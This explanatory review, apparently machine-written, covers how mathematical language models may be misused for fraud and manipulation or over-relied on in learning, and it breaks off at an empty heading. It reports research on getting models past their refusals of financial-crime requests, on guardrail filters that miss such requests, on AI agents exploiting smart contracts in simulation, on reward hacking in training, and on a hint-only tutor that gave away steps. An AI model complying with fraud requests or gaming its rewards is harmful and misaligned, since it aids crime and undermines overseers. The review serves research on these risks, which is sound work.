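# Misuse of mathematical language models and over-reliance on them: financial fraud, algorithmic manipulation and lost learning

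## What mathematical language models do, and how harm from them is measured

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue whatever a user writes. A mathematical language model is one that can solve mathematics problems or write proofs. Some get extra training in mathematics, but general-purpose chatbots now have the same skill.

Researchers worry that this skill could do harm in two ways. Misuse is deliberately using a model to harm or deceive others, for instance to commit financial fraud, manipulate a market or trick an automated decision system. Over-reliance is using a model's output when one needed to check or practice for oneself, so that errors go unnoticed or skills never form. The two require different kinds of evidence, and there is far more evidence on over-reliance, especially among students.

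### What the models can do

The best models can do ordinary coursework with little difficulty. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that models could generally solve university assignment questions, though earlier models made mistakes on the harder ones. In *AI for Mathematics* (2026), several models from 2025 or before scored above 90 on final-exam problems from Peking University's undergraduate courses. By May 2026, the strongest model on the MathArena testing platform had reached 98% on that year's USA Math Olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Two months later, a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote earned all 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 the year before, as Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless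 score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Models have also been used for research. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dating from 1859, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

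### Proof assistants and autoformalization

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code, with no conventional paper in English. The code is in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof once someone has written it in a formal language. Such a proof, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Here is a very small one:

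```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers a and b. The second line is the proof, which here only names a fact already in Lean's library. Lean compares the two lines and accepts the proof. If the statement ended in `b + a + 1` instead, Lean would report an error, because the fact on the second line would no longer match it. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, points out that a proof either compiles or fails, with no partial credit.

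A small component of Lean, the kernel, has to check every proof. Since trusting a single piece of software is risky, Lean's developers also recommend running proofs through independent checkers, as Breitner describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The Riemann proof went through several. One day after its release the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library, more than two million lines that cover most of undergraduate mathematics and a good deal beyond.)

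Writing Lean by hand is slow. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which mathematicians formalized a central theorem of Peter Scholze's, took about 18 months. In autoformalization, a language model does this work by translating ordinary mathematics, or a set of written rules, into the formal language. Taylor writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that in February 2026 autoformalizing a research paper was far from trivial and the code was very poor. By November, more than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's research community had verified papers in Lean. In *EconCSLib* (2026), Garg presents a library of 20 formalized papers on subjects such as auctions and matching markets, and estimates that formalizing one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. In a much larger project, an Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million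 lines of code, according to *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

Autoformalization makes it possible to use proofs from a model that writes fluently but makes mistakes. A model can produce a persuasive proof with a gap in it, and a second model's failure to find a gap is weak evidence that there is none. Once the argument is written in Lean, Lean's kernel checks whether the proof is valid. A person then has to read only the definitions and the statement to make sure they mean what the original meant, which is where Garg finds that errors are most common.

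### Wrong answers, and right answers that teach nothing

A trader who asks a model to design orders that will fool other firms' trading programs is misusing it. If the same trader asks for the risk on a portfolio and trades on a figure that contains an error, that is over-reliance. Nobody intended harm in the second case, and the trader may well be the one who loses money.

Over-reliance can mean accepting a wrong answer or failing to learn from a right one, and the two need different tests. Suppose a student asks a model for the integral of x·eˣ, which is x·eˣ − eˣ plus a constant. If the model returns x·eˣ + eˣ and the student hands that in, the student has accepted an error that a minute of differentiating would have exposed. If the model answers correctly, the student might copy the answer and earn full marks, but a week later be unable to integrate x·cos x, which needs the same method.

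A natural definition of good reliance on AI makes this second failure easy to overlook. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) cites Schemmer and colleagues (2023), who define appropriate reliance as following the AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. By that definition, the student who copied the correct integral relied on the model appropriately. Chen and colleagues add that in a course on proofs one also has to ask what students can later construct for themselves.

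Stronger models give less misleading guidance on hard questions, though they still give some, and proof assistants can catch more of the remaining errors. Neither improvement makes up for a student's lack of practice. A model that is nearly always right could lead students to practise less, because copying from it carries little risk.

### Why the test has to come without the AI

In a hypothetical example, two classes of equal ability take the same calculus course, but only one may use a chatbot for homework. Both take the final exam under supervision and without AI. The class without the chatbot averages 70 on homework and 65 on the exam, while the class with it averages 88 on homework and 58 on the exam. A head teacher who sees only the homework scores will conclude that the chatbot raised achievement by 18 points, even though the class that used it scored 7 points lower on the exam.

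The homework mark in the second class measures the student and the chatbot together. Learning is a change in the student, so measuring it requires testing unassisted performance, meaning how well the student does without the chatbot. Whether a skill is still worth having when the tool is always available is a fair but separate question, and nobody can judge how much the loss of a skill matters without first measuring it. In the proof course that Chen and colleagues studied at Carnegie Mellon University, students with AI support scored 2.56 points higher on homework but showed no significant advantage on the next exam.

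A fair test of this kind has to be supervised ("proctored"), or students can use a chatbot on their phones. The questions should require the same methods as the homework without repeating it, since students can memorise solutions. The comparison class matters as much as the exam, because a fall in marks from one year to the next may be due to a harder exam.

The chatbot class was doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself, as people do when they write down a shopping list. Offloading makes the task easier, and there is nothing wrong with it in general, but in a classroom the mental work was often the reason for setting the task. A teacher assigns twenty integrals so that students will practise integration. As Chen and colleagues note, whether offloading supports learning depends on what reasoning the student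 still does. A student who lets a model handle the algebra in order to concentrate on the structure of a proof may gain from it. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes another risk, in which students read a fluent explanation and mistake its fluency for their own understanding. If so, a test is a better measure of learning than students' own sense of how much they have learned.

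Withholding all help does not work either, because students who get too little help stay stuck. Yet too much help replaces the practice they would have learned from, a problem Koedinger and Aleven (2007) called the assistance dilemma. The right amount is hard to set in advance, because a hint that gets one student unstuck may solve the whole problem for another.

The two tools in the Carnegie Mellon course show how designers try to balance help with practice. One was a guarded tutor, a chatbot instructed to give hints and withhold full answers. It followed these instructions imperfectly. In one conversation, a student kept asking to be told, and the chatbot supplied first a substitution and then a factorization, though it still asked the student to explain each. The other tool gave no feedback until the student had submitted an attempt at the proof, so some practice came before any help.

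### Reading an effect size

Studies of learning use different exams, so a difference of three marks may not mean the same thing in each study. Researchers therefore often divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students fall within one SD of the average.

Suppose students without AI average 60 on an exam, students who practised with AI average 57, and the standard deviation (SD) is 15. The effect is (57 − 60) / 15, or −0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size moves a student from the 50th percentile of the group without AI to about the 42nd.

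News reports tend to give the change as a percentage of the average mark, and this can leave a very different impression. The tests in this table are all invented:

| Test | Average without AI | Average with AI | SD | Change in marks | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, mixed class | 60 | 57 | 15 | −5% | −0.2 |
| Same exam, selective class | 60 | 57 | 6 | −5% | −0.5 |
| Very hard problem set | 20 | 30 | 20 | +50% | +0.5 |
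| Easy quiz | 80 | 85 | 10 | +6% | +0.5 |

A gain of 50% and a gain of 6% are the same size in SD. The percentage is large on the hard problem set mostly because the starting average was so low. SD can also mislead, as the two exam rows show. In a selective class, where everyone scores close to the average, the same three-mark loss is more than twice as large in SD. It helps to know both figures and who took the test.

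The number of people who took the exam also matters. With two groups of about 75 students, roughly the size of those at Carnegie Mellon, a simple comparison of averages has a margin of error of about 0.32 SD in either direction, though adjusting for students' earlier marks narrows it. A study of that size can easily miss a real loss of 0.2 SD, so finding no significant difference on an exam does not show that there was no harm.

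### What each kind of evidence can answer

Much of the literature on misuse consists of published warnings. Some appear in impact statements, the parts of machine-learning papers that name possible effects on society. These warnings describe the harms that informed people fear and how they expect them to happen, but not how often they do. Safety tests add evidence of what is possible in a laboratory, by giving a model a harmful request or a tempting situation and recording what it does. Recorded cases show that someone has actually misused a model, but they cover only offenders who were noticed. An account of a fraud also may not reveal whether the model's mathematics contributed anything that a spreadsheet could not.

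Researchers study markets and scoring systems mainly through simulations. They run pricing or trading programs against one another for many rounds and check whether prices drift away from the competitive level. The result shows that a mechanism works under the simulation's assumptions, but researchers must separately test whether real markets resemble those assumptions. Some questions about proof assistants, such as what a checked proof guarantees, can instead be answered by examining the software's design.

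Evidence on learning can be much more direct. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who gets the AI, then take it away and test everyone, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the AI. Many experiments last an hour or less. Classroom trials test for the same effect over weeks or months of real teaching, but researchers have less control. For example, students in the comparison group may have their own chatbot at home.

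Large records of ordinary use show what happens outside experiments, but the people who use AI most may already differ from the rest. Chen and colleagues warn that struggling students may ask for more help, in which case heavy use would go with low marks even if the help did no harm. Difference-in-differences partly corrects for this problem by comparing the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If exam marks fell by 4 points in courses where chatbots can do the homework and by 1 point in courses where they cannot, the estimated effect is a loss of 3 points. This estimate assumes that marks in both sets of courses would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

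Surveys show what people believe they do with AI and chat logs show what they typed, but neither measures skill. To find out whether people accept wrong answers, researchers can plant mistakes in a model's output and count how many of them users accept.

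## The harms that researchers and mathematicians have warned of

Researchers who publish a new mathematical language model often add an impact statement, sometimes only a few sentences in an appendix. Five such statements, written between 2021 and 2026, warn of cheating, weaker understanding, misleading proofs and wrong numbers. None mentions financial fraud or manipulation of markets or scoring systems.

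### Impact statements in papers on mathematical models

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REAL-Prover*, describe a model that writes Lean proofs step by step, looking up useful theorems in Mathlib. They warn that a proof may be correct but too opaque to explain much to a human reader, and that "excessive reliance" on automatic proofs may keep students from understanding mathematics deeply. They also warn that training may yield proofs that are formally valid but meaningless or misleading, and that human reviewers may miss them.

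Shen and colleagues cite no evidence for any of this, though their paper has some material on opacity. For one theorem about groups, the model with lookup wrote one line naming a library theorem that states exactly the same fact, while the model without lookup worked through the argument in six lines. They call the single line more readable, and it is, but a student who wanted to know why the theorem holds would probably learn more from the six.

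The warning about education has less evidence behind it, because the experiments counted how many theorems the model could prove and involved no students. The word "excessive" also makes the claim hard to dispute, since reliance that did no harm would not be excessive. Teachers need to know how much reliance hinders learning, and by how much. Shen and colleagues trace the risk of misleading proofs partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for each success and may find ways to get the reward without doing the intended task. They had avoided this kind of training, partly because preventing such shortcuts takes careful design.

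Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, worry about academic dishonesty and about "plausible but incorrect or misleading mathematical content". They took one problem about wind on a sail, collected 100 solutions from various models, and had stronger "teacher" models criticize them. Five hours of training on 600 of these critiques raised a small model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 27% to 42%. (A separate and stricter evaluation put the starting score at 32%.)

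One of the critiques contains misleading mathematics. The solution under review gives the cube root of 2,048 as 12, when it is about 12.7. The teacher model marks this as correct, then "verifies" the answer by computing 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32, when the correct value is 27. Wang and colleagues filtered the critiques for mistakes, yet they print this one without comment as a sample of their training data. It shows how easily a wrong calculation can be mistaken for a careful check, at least with the models of early 2025, but it is not evidence that anyone uses such output to deceive people. The worry about cheating is more plausible, but students who want to cheat can already use a general-purpose chatbot and don't need a new training method.

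In *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) warn that over-reliance might impede learners' critical thinking and problem-solving. Their experiments tested only models. They padded grade-school problems with story detail until the text was about five times as long, and the commercial models they tested then scored about 15 percentage points lower on average. This result is relevant to over-reliance, if at all, because a student who trusted those models would have copied more mistakes on the longer problems.

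An older warning, that a model's correct answers can be unreliable, has better support. Piekos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2021), in *Measuring and Improving BERT's Mathematical Abilities by Predicting the Order of Reasoning*, tested BERT, an early Google language model, on word problems with five possible answers. Their improved version chose correctly 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then posed each question five times, moving the correct answer to a different position each time, and the score fell to 11% when they gave credit only if the model chose correctly every time. Plain BERT tended to pick whichever option stood out, such as a number ending in zero.

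Piekos and colleagues conclude that wrong numbers could lead to bad decisions, and that people may assume an answer is roughly the right size when it is not. They had at least measured this fault in BERT, but the model did barely better than guessing, so its faults are weak evidence about models that now solve olympiad problems.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied the proof course at Carnegie Mellon, foresee much less harm. Their system, DAPS, picks out library theorems that may help with a given Lean proof. The drawback they name is that mathematicians working in areas that the libraries cover poorly may get worse suggestions. They foresee no misuse risks "beyond those general to AI systems for mathematical reasoning". They do not list those general risks, so it is unclear whether they had fraud, cheating or any specific risk in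 mind.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Chen, Jiang and colleagues also include the checklist that their statement answers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete this checklist at the end of each paper. One question is whether the paper discusses both the possible benefits and the possible harms of the work to society. Authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" must explain why the work has no effect on society or why the paper doesn't discuss it. Reviewers take the checklist into account. According to the instructions, "yes" is generally preferable to "no", but "no" is not usually a reason to reject a paper.

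The easiest way to complete this item is to write a sentence or two about a harm that nobody would dispute. Such a sentence may be sincere, but researchers would probably write something similar whether or not they thought the danger was serious.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will cause a certain harm. If researchers were asked for a warning, and would write it in 80% of the cases where the danger is real and 70% of the cases where it is not, reading it should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%. If nobody had asked, and researchers would volunteer the warning in 40% of the real cases and 5% of the others, reading it should raise the estimate to about 47%. For the same reason, the absence of specific misuse concerns in the DAPS statement is weak evidence of safety.

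The checklist's guidance is more thoughtful than many of the answers authors give. Under that guidance, authors should consider harms that arise when a technology works correctly, when it gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it. All three apply to mathematical models.

The guidance may also help to explain why fraud does not come up. Authors should point out a harmful use if there is a direct path to it from their work. A better image generator has a direct path to faked pictures of real people. A better general method for training neural networks does not, even though it would also speed up the making of such fakes, so its inventors need not mention them. A model that is better at algebra looks more like the general method. Researchers could therefore leave out fraud whatever they thought of the risk, and its absence from these five statements should reassure nobody. (Not every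 impact statement answers this form, and other conferences have their own rules.)

### Mathematics as a dual-use tool

Mathematicians also argue that, even without language models, mathematics can be dual-use, meaning that it can serve good or harmful ends with little or no change. Chiodo (2026) makes this argument in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, drawing on a course for Cambridge students that began in 2016.

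In one exercise from the course, Alice and Bob exchange coded messages, and the students work out that an eavesdropper, Eve, can read them. The students must then decide whom to tell, and their answer changes as they learn more about the people involved, though the mathematics stays the same. At first they want to warn Alice and Bob. When they learn that Eve works for the police and that Alice and Bob are suspects in a crime, they would rather help Eve. They change their minds again when they hear that the country has a poor human rights record and that the suspects may be dissidents.

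The real cases come largely from cryptography. Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two people agree on a secret number even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. They openly choose a prime p and a base g. One person picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and does the same with gᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send 8 and 19, and both get 2.

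An eavesdropper who wants to recover a or b faces an extremely long calculation if p is large, but most of that calculation depends only on p. Anyone who completes that part once can quickly break every later exchange that uses the same prime, and many developers had built the same few primes into their software. Chiodo recounts that in 2015 a team of security researchers showed it could complete the long part for a 512-bit prime in little more than a week, then break a single exchange in about 70 seconds. The team estimated that a government could do the same for common 1,024-bit primes in under a year, with hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The result that helps engineers repair the software can also help a spy agency read the traffic.

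Such tools can also reach people who could never have built them. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for more than five years. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Hackers soon used it to build WannaCry, which locked people's files, demanded a ransom and forced some British hospitals to turn patients away. Chiodo adds that new mathematics can make old work more dangerous, since language models can now search and interpret stores of intercepted messages that were once too large for anyone to read.

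Chiodo does not present the cases from finance as dual use. Some are plain misconduct by people with mathematical training, and the mathematics may have contributed little. LIBOR was an interest rate based on daily submissions from 16 large banks. Tom Hayes, a trader with a degree in mathematics and engineering, served five years in prison over allegations of bribing people in the industry to skew their banks' submissions. In 2025 a court overturned his conviction because the jury had not received proper directions. The alleged scheme depended far more on contacts at other banks than on mathematics. At the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, executives with degrees in mathematics or computer science used their access to accounts and customers' trust to move deposits to a sister trading firm, which lost much of the money.

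Quantitative skill may have mattered more in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices fell by 9% and recovered, all within 36 minutes. A trader with an unusual gift for spotting patterns made $900,000 that day, apparently by spoofing, which means misleading others about the market by placing orders one intends to cancel. Chiodo chose these cases because the people involved had mathematical training, so we cannot tell from them whether such training makes fraud more likely.

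The remaining finance cases are closer to over-reliance. The Black–Scholes equation of 1973 gave traders a way to price options, contracts that let the holder buy something later at a fixed price. The equation assumes, among other things, that prices always fluctuate by about the same amount. Many traders used it as if it always held, and Chiodo blames this for the crash of October 1987. Before the 2008 crisis, banks relied on another formula, which treated the rarest failures as nearly unrelated, to estimate the chance that many mortgages would fail together.

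If two mortgage borrowers each have a 5% chance of defaulting and their defaults are independent, the chance that both default is 0.25%. If both work at the same factory and would default only if it closed, the chance is 5%, 20 times as high. Financial institutions eventually wrote down about $420 billion of securities built on such mortgages. Chiodo concludes that "If we don't understand the derivation, then we can't know the limitations." The same applies to a risk figure from a chatbot, and the user may never see how it was derived.

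The dual-use argument shows that people can use mathematics to do harm, but not how often they do so or whether language models make it more common. The argument applies equally to spreadsheets and to arithmetic done by hand.

### The premises behind each warning

Each warning assumes that the model has the relevant skill, that the lack of that skill was the obstacle before, that people will use the model in the harmful way, and that harm will result. Impact statements tend to include the first and last of these premises and leave out the two in between.

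| Premise | Fraud | Manipulation | Learning | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the skill | It can produce convincing false figures | It can work out how to fool a trading or scoring program | It can do the homework | Benchmarks, safety tests |
| The skill was the missing ingredient | Would-be fraudsters lacked the mathematics | Would-be manipulators lacked the mathematics | Doing the work oneself was what built the skill | Comparisons of people with and without the model |
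| People use it this way | Fraudsters use models for calculations | Traders or applicants use models to find weak points | Students hand over work they needed to practice | Recorded cases, usage records, chat logs, surveys |
| Harm follows | Victims lose money they would otherwise have kept | Prices or decisions get worse | Students do worse without the AI | Loss figures for fraud, simulations and market data for manipulation, supervised tests for learning |

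The models clearly have the skill for much of the mathematics involved, but that is only one premise in the chain. Someone who is certain of it, and who gives each of the other three premises an even chance if the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of the whole chain at one in eight. A higher benchmark score would not change this figure, which already assumes that the models have the skill.

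The fraud claim is most doubtful where it assumes that a lack of mathematics was holding fraudsters back. A spreadsheet can already produce believable returns for a fake investment fund, but the fund also needs investors, a plausible manager and somewhere to put the money.

Manipulating a scoring system raises a similar doubt. A lender might award two points for each year at the same address, subtract three for each credit card, and approve anyone with at least ten points. An applicant with eight years and three cards has seven points and can pass by closing one card. The arithmetic is easy, but applicants usually don't know the rule, so a model would help most if it could infer the rule from past decisions. In markets, harm might not require bad intentions. If firms let programs set their prices, the programs might learn to keep prices high even though the firms never agreed to it.

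The claim about learning assumes much less about people's motives, since a student only has to want to finish the homework, not to deceive anyone or even to cheat. Researchers can also test most of this causal chain at once with a randomized experiment. For fraud, they can at most have volunteers act out part of the crime or study offenders who were caught, because they cannot randomly assign chatbots to real fraudsters.

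## Financial fraud: safety tests and recorded cases

A fraudster may need to persuade a victim, forge records, design a scheme or find a flaw in financial software. Mathematics matters far more for some of these tasks than others, so evidence that AI helps fraudsters does not necessarily show that its mathematical skill helps them.

### Where fraud needs mathematics

Persuading a fraud victim takes hardly any mathematics. The victim has to trust a stranger and send money, and the only number involved may be a rate of return that the fraudster made up. Fluent language, a familiar voice and a plausible face matter much more.

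Forging financial records takes some arithmetic, because a careful reader can check the records against one another. If a company's books show $40,000 in the bank at the start of March, $25,000 coming in and $18,000 going out, the end-of-month bank statement has to show $47,000. This is primary-school mathematics, and a spreadsheet can repeat it across hundreds of records. The forger still has to make the documents look genuine, which depends on images and wording.

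Designing a fraudulent scheme mostly takes knowledge of law, accounting and the checks that banks and auditors carry out. Mathematics can show how long a scheme will last, but starting one doesn't require that calculation. In a Ponzi scheme, for example, the organizer pays earlier investors with later investors' money. If the organizer promises to double everyone's money in a year, and everyone then withdraws it, new deposits must double every year. A scheme that took in $1 million in its first year would need more than $1 billion in its eleventh, so it must eventually collapse.

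Mathematics matters most for flaws in software that handles money. Suppose a trading program owes a customer 10.4 units of a currency and can pay only whole units. If it rounds down, the customer loses 0.4 of a unit. If it rounds up, the program gives away 0.6 of a unit that belongs to other users. One such payment does little damage, but software can make thousands of them, and working out how the errors add up can be a hard problem. (Taking money this way is closer to theft than to fraud, since the attacker may not have to deceive anyone.)

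### Whether models refuse to help

*FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,881 open requests for help with financial misconduct, in English and Chinese. They cover 11 financial crimes, including forgery, false invoicing, money laundering and market manipulation, and three kinds of ethical violation, such as harming a client's interests. About two thirds come from court judgments and mock exams for financial analysts, which language models summarized and rewrote as user questions. The rest come from earlier public datasets. Three graduate students in finance checked the requests.

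Hou and colleagues gave the requests to six fairly small models. Another model graded each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 10 (full compliance), and only a 10 counted as compliance. The five general-purpose models complied with almost none of the plain requests. XuanYuan, which specializes in finance, complied with about 35% of the English requests about financial crimes. When the researchers tried to get around refusals, average compliance with those requests ranged from 32% to 94%, depending on the model. They also tried one of their methods on two much stronger models, with 25 requests per category. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 complied with 35% of the financial crime requests and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 89%.

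The near-zero rates on plain requests result partly from how Hou and colleagues built the test. They kept a rewritten request only if Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models they tested, consistently refused it. If a model refuses 60 out of 100 criminal requests and researchers keep only those 60, the model will seem to refuse nearly everything. This selection suits the test's main purpose, which was to study how easily someone can undo a refusal, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often models refuse in general.

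Compliance also does not show that a model gave useful help. The grader judged whether a reply fully answered a harmful request, but nobody tested whether the plan would work. When the researchers tried to get around refusals, models were especially likely to comply with requests about false invoicing and misappropriation of funds. Hou and colleagues suspect this is because court cases and regulators' reports describe the steps in detail. If so, a criminal could learn much the same from those documents. Refusal rates are even less informative about mathematics, because much of the arithmetic in a fraud is the same as in honest bookkeeping.

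Companies can also screen requests with a separate filter, called a guardrail model. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of these filters in eight areas, including finance. They drew the finance rules from bodies such as the US Treasury, the OECD and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. They then had language models with weak safety training write examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics.

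The best filter for finance, IBM's Granite Guardian (3B), caught 86% of the harmful examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful examples caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 90.4 out of 100. Three filters, including one from OpenAI and one from Microsoft, scored zero. A company that uses a general content filter may therefore have almost no protection against requests for help with fraud, unless the chatbot refuses them.

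Even the best filter could raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Its two scores imply that, in a test with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, about 95% of its alarms were correct and it wrongly flagged about 4.3% of the harmless examples. At those rates, if only 100 of 100,000 real messages were harmful, it would catch 86 of them and wrongly flag about 4,300 others. The real number of false alarms would probably be much lower, because Kang and colleagues designed their harmless examples to resemble the harmful ones.

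### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with total losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, or 71%. The complaints came through the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI's annual report had not included such figures before.

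The FBI describes scammers who use chatbots to generate thousands of conversations, each worded differently. Others clone the voice of a relative in distress, make fake videos of celebrities recommending investments, or write emails that seem to come from a company's chief executive. KTVU also mentions fake identification documents. All of these scams depend on imitating people or documents and require no mathematical skill.

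Americans lost $21 billion to online crime that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. About 4% of those losses were AI-related, as were about 7% of losses to investment scams. The true shares may be higher, because the FBI believes many victims do not realize that a scammer used AI.

But the figures could also exaggerate AI's contribution. IC3 uses the label "AI Related" in addition to the main crime type, to track the tools involved in a crime. If a scammer takes $100,000 from someone after using a chatbot only to correct grammar, the whole $100,000 may count as an AI-related loss. The totals also don't show a trend. Losses to investment scams rose by 44% in 2024 and by 32% in 2025, but the FBI has no AI figures from earlier years to compare with these increases.

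The FBI's IC3 figures have no separate category for forged receipts and false accounts, where arithmetic might matter more. A company that falsifies its own books may never appear in the figures, because IC3 relies on complaints from people who know they have lost money.

### Cases that AI companies have caught

AI companies see a different part of the problem because they can examine what their own users did. Anthropic (2025) reported that AI was used in a romance-scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards and services that create synthetic identities. A romance scam depends on fluent conversation. Creating a synthetic identity is more like forging a set of records, because the invented person's details have to agree with one another, but this takes little mathematics.

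Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. In another case, a French-speaking criminal ran a store for stolen card records. The same person downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left there. The model's programming skill could help with a project like this, but its algebra skill would add little.

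Anthropic tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm someone did with AI than they would have done without it, by considering speed, scale and depth. That comparison is hard to make from a single case. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical, so readers cannot infer from them which kinds of misuse are common.

Only one case of misuse, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. The fraudsters evidently managed without the best mathematical models available. They may have wanted to use them but been prevented by the stronger safeguards Anthropic gives those models.

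### What a model adds to a spreadsheet

An invented example shows how to separate the contributions of mathematics and language to fraud. A fraudster has $10,000 to spend on promoting a fake investment fund, and needs account statements that add up and someone to talk to potential investors. Hired writers cost $20 per conversation, while a model costs 50 cents. One conversation in 500 leads to a victim, who loses $5,000.

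| Who prepares the statements | Who talks to investors | Cost of statements | Time for statements | Conversations | Expected losses to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster with a spreadsheet | Hired writers | $0 | 1 day | 500 | $5,000 |
| Accountant | Hired writers | $1,000 | 3 days | 450 | $4,500 |
| Model | Hired writers | $10 | 10 minutes | About 500 | About $5,000 |
| Model | Model | $10 | 10 minutes | About 20,000 | About $200,000 |

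Using the model for the statements saves a day compared with the spreadsheet, or $990 compared with the accountant, and has little effect on victims' losses. Using it for the conversations makes those losses about 40 times as large, almost entirely because cheap generated language allows many more attempts.

The result depends on the invented prices and on the assumption that the model persuades people as often as the writers do. If the model succeeded a tenth as often, expected losses would still be about $20,000, four times as much as with the writers. The table also leaves out one advantage the model has over an accountant, who might refuse to take part or go to the police. But a model can refuse too, and the company that runs it may notice what the user is doing, as Anthropic did.

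Mathematics would contribute more to a fraud involving a calculation that no spreadsheet and few accountants could do. The best place to look for such cases is software.

### Flaws in smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically. Some run currency exchanges or make loans. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), a flaw can cause an instant, irreversible loss, so developers often pay specialists to check the code before releasing it.

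In November 2025 an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, by exploiting a small arithmetic flaw in the direction its code rounded numbers. Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe this theft in a study of whether AI agents (models that can use tools and work through a task in many steps) could carry out similar attacks. They give no indication that the Balancer attacker used AI.

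Xiao and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave ten models copies of the contracts on a simulated blockchain, with up to an hour for each attempt. Together, the models succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550 million in simulated money. Since a model might have read about an old attack during training, the researchers looked separately at attacks from after the models' training data ended. Between them, three of the models succeeded on 19 of these contracts, about 56%, and could have taken up to $4.6 million. Two of the flaws accounted for 92% of that value.

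In a harder test, Xiao and colleagues had two agents search 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. One contract had a function that should only have estimated a user's rewards but also credited the user with extra tokens. The other did not properly restrict who could withdraw certain fees. Neither flaw was mathematical. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

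The cost of this search matters more than the difficulty of the two flaws. Running one of the agents, based on GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and left a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. If a human specialist charged $200 to check each contract, the same search would cost almost $570,000, so no thief would pay for it. If the agent's cost halved, the profit would grow to about $1,950. A small fall in cost can therefore make a whole class of attacks worthwhile, even if the model is no better at mathematics than the specialist.

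Other contracts have flaws that are more mathematical. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classified 541 real attacks by underlying cause. Accounting errors made up 32% and price manipulation 23%, while most of the rest came from failures to check who was using a function or what they had entered. An accounting error may involve only simple subtraction, so these shares are at best a rough guide to how many attacks require mathematical skill.

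Huang and colleagues told agents the location and type of each flaw, then had them attempt the attack in a simulation. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, averaged 44% of the original attacker's profit, at a cost of $2.39 per case. When it had to find the flaw itself, it named the right function about half the time. Its repairs stopped the attack without disrupting legitimate transactions in only 23% of the cases where the researchers could test a repair. Many contracts cannot be changed after release, so searching those contracts for flaws helps most before release.

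These studies are the best evidence that technical skill in a model could make financial crime easier. But they mix mathematics with programming, and neither measures how much the mathematics contributed. To find out, researchers could compare models that are equally good at programming but differ in mathematical skill, and see whether their profits differ more for accounting errors than for missing access checks.

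Models also have trouble recognizing contracts designed to steal. In *The Deception Delta*, Schefold (2026) gave 22 models the compiled code of disguised malicious contracts, and only five detected more than half of them.

### Models that warn investors

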